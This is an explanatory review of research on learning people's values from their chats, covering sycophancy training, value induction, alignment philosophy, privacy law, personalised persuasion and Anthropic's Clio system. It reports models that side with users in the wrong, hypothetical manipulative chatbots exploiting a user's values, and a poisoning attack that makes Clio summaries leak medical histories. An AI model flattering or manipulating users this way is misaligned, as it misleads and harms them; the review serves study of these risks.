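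The model still distinguished between the two groups of stories, but it sided with people more readily in both, so it also cleared more of those whom the forum had found blameless. Asking for honesty helped only a little. Among people in the wrong, the share it cleared rose by 11 points for those who asked it to tell them directly if they were at fault, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

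Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with each user's goal stated openly. This time the model sided at least 96% of the time with users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else. Neither version of the training made its verdicts follow actual fault more closely. This casts doubt on the idea that knowing users better will cure flattery. A system that inferred from Ruth's chats that she wanted reassurance could keep flattering her even if it stopped flattering users who didn't want it.

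The experiment is limited because the users were simulated, the main model was small, and the forum's verdict is only a stand-in for who was at fault. Five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also sided with people in the wrong more than the models they were built from, even when asked to be honest, though they differ from those models in other ways. Standard tests of flattery and empathy didn't detect the change in Zhang and colleagues' own models. The mix of users in the training data can therefore change a model's behavior without these tests showing it, so developers who train on user reactions should measure its effect directly.

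### Training a shared model towards chosen values

A developer might instead choose which values a model should express and train it to express them. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* with fifteen values, including empathy, honesty and creativity, as well as deception and violence for comparison.

The researchers started with public collections of paired answers in which a person or a model had marked one answer as better. A language model labelled the values in each answer. For honesty, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty, and marked that answer as better regardless of the original judgment. They trained eight open models on the pairs for each value and added an instruction to express that value.

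For models that had already been through a developer's usual training, most of the increase in answers expressing the chosen value came from the instruction. One such model, Mistral-Instruct, expressed the value in 2.8% of its answers at first, 4.5% after further training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both.

Models trained towards one value also expressed related ones. For example, those trained towards creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained towards justice also expressed fairness. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle go together in a similar way, although the pattern here could partly reflect near-synonyms in the labels. When the researchers trained finished models towards deception, the values those models expressed most were transparency and accountability, probably because their earlier safety training outweighed the new training.

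The training also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. When given 500 such requests, models trained towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more of them than the original models did, and models trained towards violence or deception refused fewer. Models trained towards creativity refused the fewest. A company that learned from its users' chats that they valued creativity, and trained its model accordingly, could make the model less safe even if it changed nothing labelled as safety.

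Training towards each of the fifteen values also made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Arora and colleagues treat this as a side effect of training towards values. But they compared each model with its original version, and all the training pairs came from the same four collections, so the shared rise may come from those collections and have little to do with any particular value. Training another model on randomly chosen pairs from the same collections would show how much of the rise they explain.

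The labels are another weakness. When people checked answers that the labelling model had marked as empathetic, they agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 94% for respect for the law. Arora and colleagues also define an AI's values as traits that its text can express, so a model can become more "just" by mentioning justice more often. The study doesn't show that the model's decisions became fairer.

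How developers describe a value may matter as much as which value they choose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when a scoring guide describes supportiveness in terms of validation or deference, training can amplify those parts into a habit of agreeing. Supportiveness could mean telling Ruth that her plan is wonderful or helping her find a carer. If researchers learned from conversations only that people value support, a developer would still have to decide which to reward.

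### From what people value to what an AI should do

All of these methods can make a model reflect what people want, but some of people's observed values should not be built into a machine, however accurately they are measured. A landlord's messages might show that he cares about keeping certain families out of his building. Someone else's might show that he always chooses an easy evening over the phone call he promised himself he would make. Schwartz's theory can't be used to decide which values to exclude, because it describes what people prioritise and does not classify any value as good or bad in itself.

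In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. He argues that none is enough alone, because people can want things that harm themselves or others. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. If developers instead tried to find the true morality and program it in, he argues, they would be imposing their view on everyone else, because people disagree deeply about what the true morality is.

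Gabriel considers three ways to look for such principles. One is to search for an overlapping consensus, such as support for basic human rights among people who justify them differently. Another is to ask what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, where they didn't know their own place in society. A third is to combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure. Conversations could help with finding consensus and with combining views, and the moral graph is one attempt to combine them. They are much less useful for the veil of ignorance, because people in chat logs know their own place in society, and what a landlord says about tenants, for example, may reflect a landlord's interests.

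*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target even in principle. According to the paper, a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The standard theory of rational choice also provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. The paper instead proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards.

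Ruth's job shows the appeal of this. A system that checks prescriptions in her pharmacy should flag a dangerous dose whether she values caution or speed, and we wouldn't want it to learn her attitude to risk from her messages. A general assistant has a much vaguer role. We expect it to be honest and to refuse to help with serious harm, but its role doesn't determine whether it should advise Ruth to move.

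The difficulty for both proposals is that someone has to set the standards. If a company writes them, its staff have put their own values in place of the users'. If stakeholders negotiate them, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, what they vote on and what happens when they can't agree. Those who favour learning from people can fairly say that developers who don't observe people's values often have to assume them. But a developer who trains on whatever users happen to reward is still setting a standard. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training produced a definite standard for when to take someone's side, which depended on who was in the training data.

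This reply shows that observed values are needed as evidence, but not that they are decisive. Knowing that most people would accept a rule is relevant to whether the rule is fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because a majority can be content with a rule that treats a minority badly. The landlord's wishes are evidence about the landlord, and his tenants' objections count even if they never use a chatbot.

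Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that values depend so much on the situation that people should shape a system's behaviour while they use it, instead of having developers infer or fix values in advance. In their study, twelve researchers kept diaries of moments when a language model's response felt wrong, then designed ways to intervene. They wanted to understand and adjust what the model was doing, and some wanted the option of not using it at all. Such a small group, drawn from the organisers' academic networks, can't show what most users want. But the approach would suit Ruth, whose assistant could tell her that it had been putting her father first in its advice and ask whether she wanted that.

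Ruth still couldn't settle everything that way, because her choices affect people who aren't part of the conversation. It is probably most defensible for shared standards to set what an assistant owes everyone, and for observed values to guide it within those limits. If Ruth asks for help weighing the job, the assistant could reasonably use her profile to decide whether to start with her career or her father's care. If she asks whether he is safe alone after two falls, it should give her the same honest answer it would give anyone. It is less clear what it should do if she asks it to stop mentioning the falls. Her request may be a considered choice about her own life or a moment of weakness, and the difference matters for her father too.

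## What are the risks to the people whose conversations are read?

An assistant that knows whether to start with Ruth's career or her father's care must have some record of what she has said about both. Anyone else who obtained that record could learn things she never meant to tell them, or use her priorities to influence her. The record would also contain a good deal about her father and brother, who never agreed to be in it.

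### What ordinary text gives away

Language models can infer facts that a writer never states. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models text from real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as the author's location, income and sex. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95%. People doing the same job cost about 100 times as much and took 240 times as long. Anonymising the text didn't prevent the inferences. Current models can presumably do at least as well.

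More recent work uses this kind of attack as the standard test of anonymisation. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) instructs a model to infer personal attributes from meaning, context and style as well as explicit identifiers. Such an attacker can succeed by combining weak clues. Suppose one user in ten belongs to a certain religion, and each of four unrelated remarks is twice as likely to come from a member as from anyone else. One remark raises the chance that the writer is a member from 10% to 18%, and all four raise it to 64%.

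Values can also be clues to a person's religion or politics, because some of them, such as tradition, are closely connected with one or the other. One woman in the study by Koo and colleagues saw on a chart that her universalism had risen over the years in chats with her friends, and she connected this with her move from the political right to the left. Someone who had only the chart might have guessed that her politics had shifted this way.

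Wrong guesses can also do harm. Yun and colleagues give an example in which a user complained about politics and about being bored at work on election day, and a model concluded that the user hadn't voted. The user could have voted before work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that tools for inferring unobservable traits are inherently prone to error. It adds that a model can guess correctly about someone using only patterns in other people's data, so Ruth can't fully protect herself by saying little.

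### How EU law treats inferred traits

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing certain kinds of personal data unless one of its exceptions applies. *Special (Category) Edition*, a commentary from the law firm Wyrick, quotes the list, which includes data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Values as such aren't on the list, so a note that Ruth cares about achievement would normally be ordinary personal data. But a note that she plans her week around Mass would fall under Article 9 because it reveals her religious beliefs.

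In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their private interests, and an official website published the declarations. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* explains that the declarations named the person's spouse or partner, so a reader could infer the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that Article 9 applies. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the article covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* notes that the question before the Court also mentioned political opinions and trade union membership.

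If someone could infer a person's religion or politics from a value profile, the profile may therefore need the same protection as a record that states them. It's less clear how strong the inference has to be. A partner's name is fairly direct evidence of sexual orientation, while a high score for tradition makes religious belief only somewhat more likely. If every weak correlation counted, nearly all personal data would be sensitive.

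In draft guidelines on scientific research, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which issues guidance on the GDPR, describes a few ways to use sensitive data lawfully. Where no EU or national law permits the use, it says researchers can ask for explicit consent. They may also be able to use data that the person concerned has clearly made public, for example on social media. This could cover a Reddit user's post about her own faith, but presumably not what the post says about her sister's.

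Koo and colleagues recruited nobody in the UK or the EU because of data-handling restrictions in their ethics protocol. This caution protects people there, but it also leaves them out of the evidence.

### Does knowing someone make persuasion more effective?

A persuader who knew Ruth's values could pick the argument most likely to move her. Experiments give this worry only mixed support.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking positive result. People debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents were given personal information about them. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the study had 900 participants, and GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. The 2026 paper also gives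 GPT-4 a "success rate" of 64.4%. This is probably the same result converted to a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal 64.4%, and not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. Because the comparison changes both the debater and the information, it can't show how much the information contributed.

Studies that compare tailored AI messages with generic ones tend to find smaller effects. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored messages to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages worked no better than one well-crafted message for everyone. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites another study that found only modest gains from tailoring. One possible reason is that most of a message's persuasive effect comes from good general arguments. This would fit the finding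 by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that much of AI persuaders' advantage comes from the amount of information they supply.

Psychological information may help a persuader more than demographic facts do. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which AI-written political ads were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities, though the effects on individuals were small. But the experiments on the two kinds of information differ in many other ways, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls it premature to conclude that psychological data work better.

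*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, personalised to the reader or personalised to the wrong kind of reader. The correctly personalised appeals raised more than the generic ones in one of two studies, and the wrongly personalised ones consistently did worst. Errors in today's value profiles therefore give people some protection from targeted persuasion, but that protection will weaken as the profiles improve.

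Small effects are also useful to anyone who contacts enough people. If tailoring raised the share of people persuaded from 5.0% to 5.2% (invented numbers), a campaign reaching a million people would persuade 2,000 more, even though the effect on Ruth alone would be negligible.

These experiments used a few facts or test scores about each person, usually in a single message or a short debate. A companion chatbot might have months of conversation and its user's trust. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. Their study didn't test whether this works, but most participants came to believe that AI can understand human values. People may be less guarded with a system they think understands them. Still, feeling understood doesn't always change what people do. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not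 Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

Suppose the hospital that wants to hire Ruth ran a recruitment chatbot that had access to her remark about organising her life around other people. The chatbot could tell her that taking the job would be the first big decision in ten years that was really hers. A friend might tell her the same thing, but the chatbot would say it whether or not the move was good for her. Checking its facts wouldn't expose this problem, because the statement may be true.

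A manipulative system could also ask questions that seem harmless. Staab and colleagues raise the possibility of chatbots that use such questions to extract personal information. A friend might ask Ruth, "What would you do if your brother took over the visits?" to understand her better, but her answer would also show a recruiter what to offer her.

### The other people in the chat

The participants in Koo and colleagues' study agreed to take part, but their chat logs also contained messages from friends, relatives and coworkers. To understand Ruth's replies, the model would have to read what her brother wrote about their father.

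Koo and colleagues compared models using their own chats, with explicit consent from everyone in those chats. For the participants' logs, they describe mostly technical protections, such as replacing names and discarding the text. These reduce the chance of harm to the other people in the chats, but they don't replace asking for their consent.

Asking everyone for consent would change which conversations researchers could study. If each of the ten other people in a group chat had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. The study would mostly include small groups and one-to-one chats. Researchers could instead delete the messages of anyone who refuses, but that would remove the question that gives Ruth's "Then I'd go" its meaning.

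People who aren't in the conversation have even less say. If Ruth tells a chatbot that her father is ill, he may never find out that she did. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes a collective problem in which people lose privacy when others give up data. Individual consent can't solve this problem, because Ruth can consent to sharing her own information but not her father's diagnosis.

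### Protecting private chats

Researchers can analyse chats on computers they control, as Koo and colleagues did, so that the text never goes to an AI company. The drawback is a weaker model, because it has to fit on a single graphics processor. Koo and colleagues expect larger models to handle sarcasm better. This drawback should shrink as small models improve. In Value Faces, the participant's browser reads the exported file and sends only the messages, after the participant has seen a preview and confirmed the upload.

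Removing names is easy, but people can still be recognised without them. Value Faces replaces each sender's name with a label such as "Conversation Partner 2". Ruth's messages would still describe a hospital pharmacist whose father has Parkinson's disease and has fallen twice, and who has an offer to run a department four hours away. Any of her colleagues would recognise her. Researchers could delete those details too, but her remarks would then be much less informative about her values.

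The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous only if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about them, or deduce enough about them to single them out. Data that fails one of these criteria isn't automatically personal, but it needs closer examination.

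A value profile could fail the test even without any text. If we record each of ten values only as low, medium or high, there are 59,049 possible profiles. With nineteen values, there are more than a billion. Many of these combinations are unlikely because values are related, and measurement errors make profiles harder to match. But someone with a second profile of Ruth, such as her answers to another survey, might still pick her out.

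Koo and colleagues discarded all message text after labelling and kept only numbers. Yun and colleagues kept chat logs and interview recordings on encrypted drives and deleted them after 30 days. Deletion limits what a later leak could expose, but it prevents other researchers from checking the labels. This is a particular problem for studies of change, because if a better model comes out halfway through a five-year study, researchers can't use it to relabel the early conversations.

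Some participants in Koo and colleagues' pilot sessions held back their most sensitive chats even after learning that the researchers wouldn't keep the text.

### Studying groups instead of individuals

A different approach is to let nobody see individual results. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, now called Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude.

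1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants help with, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

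An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final summaries, but Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, such as a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that these layers can fail. In tests on the researchers' own copy of Anthropic's system, using synthetic medical chats, an attacker who could add conversations to the data could sometimes make the summaries reveal a target's medical history. This worked for up to 65% of targets when the attacker already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom.

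Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from summaries it planned to publish, and they couldn't. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't easily trace the published summaries to individuals, but it didn't test attacks in which someone plants conversations. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that such attacks are possible but considers them impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was running or what it was about. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know.

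One defence is to require larger groups, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. But larger minimums hide rare topics, including value tensions. At the rate Poole and Jahanbakhsh found in WildChat, 250,000 conversations would include about 575 opening requests with a value tension. Spread evenly over the 132 pairs of values in their written dilemmas, that is about four per pair. A minimum of 50 conversations would hide every pair, though in practice a few common conflicts, such as family against career, might still appear.

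Errors are also harder to find when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. The appendix warns that the system will assign an attitude to every user if the question demands one, for example by deciding that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. A study of values would therefore need a "no data" option. It would also need its own accuracy checks, because the published ones cover only conversation topics.

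For research on value structure, Clio's greatest drawback is that it can't follow anyone over time. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that the system never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, and each study in the pilot drew a new sample. If 50% of users put family first in March and 50% do in November, nobody could have changed, or everybody could have, half in each direction.

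Researchers need people's agreement to follow them over time. Anthropic also runs interview studies, and if someone takes part in more than one, it may analyse their answers together to see how their views change. Volunteers may differ from other users, but researchers can ask them what they meant and compare their answers with a questionnaire. Ruth could agree to years of this, but her father's illness would come up in nearly every session, so someone would have to ask for his agreement too.
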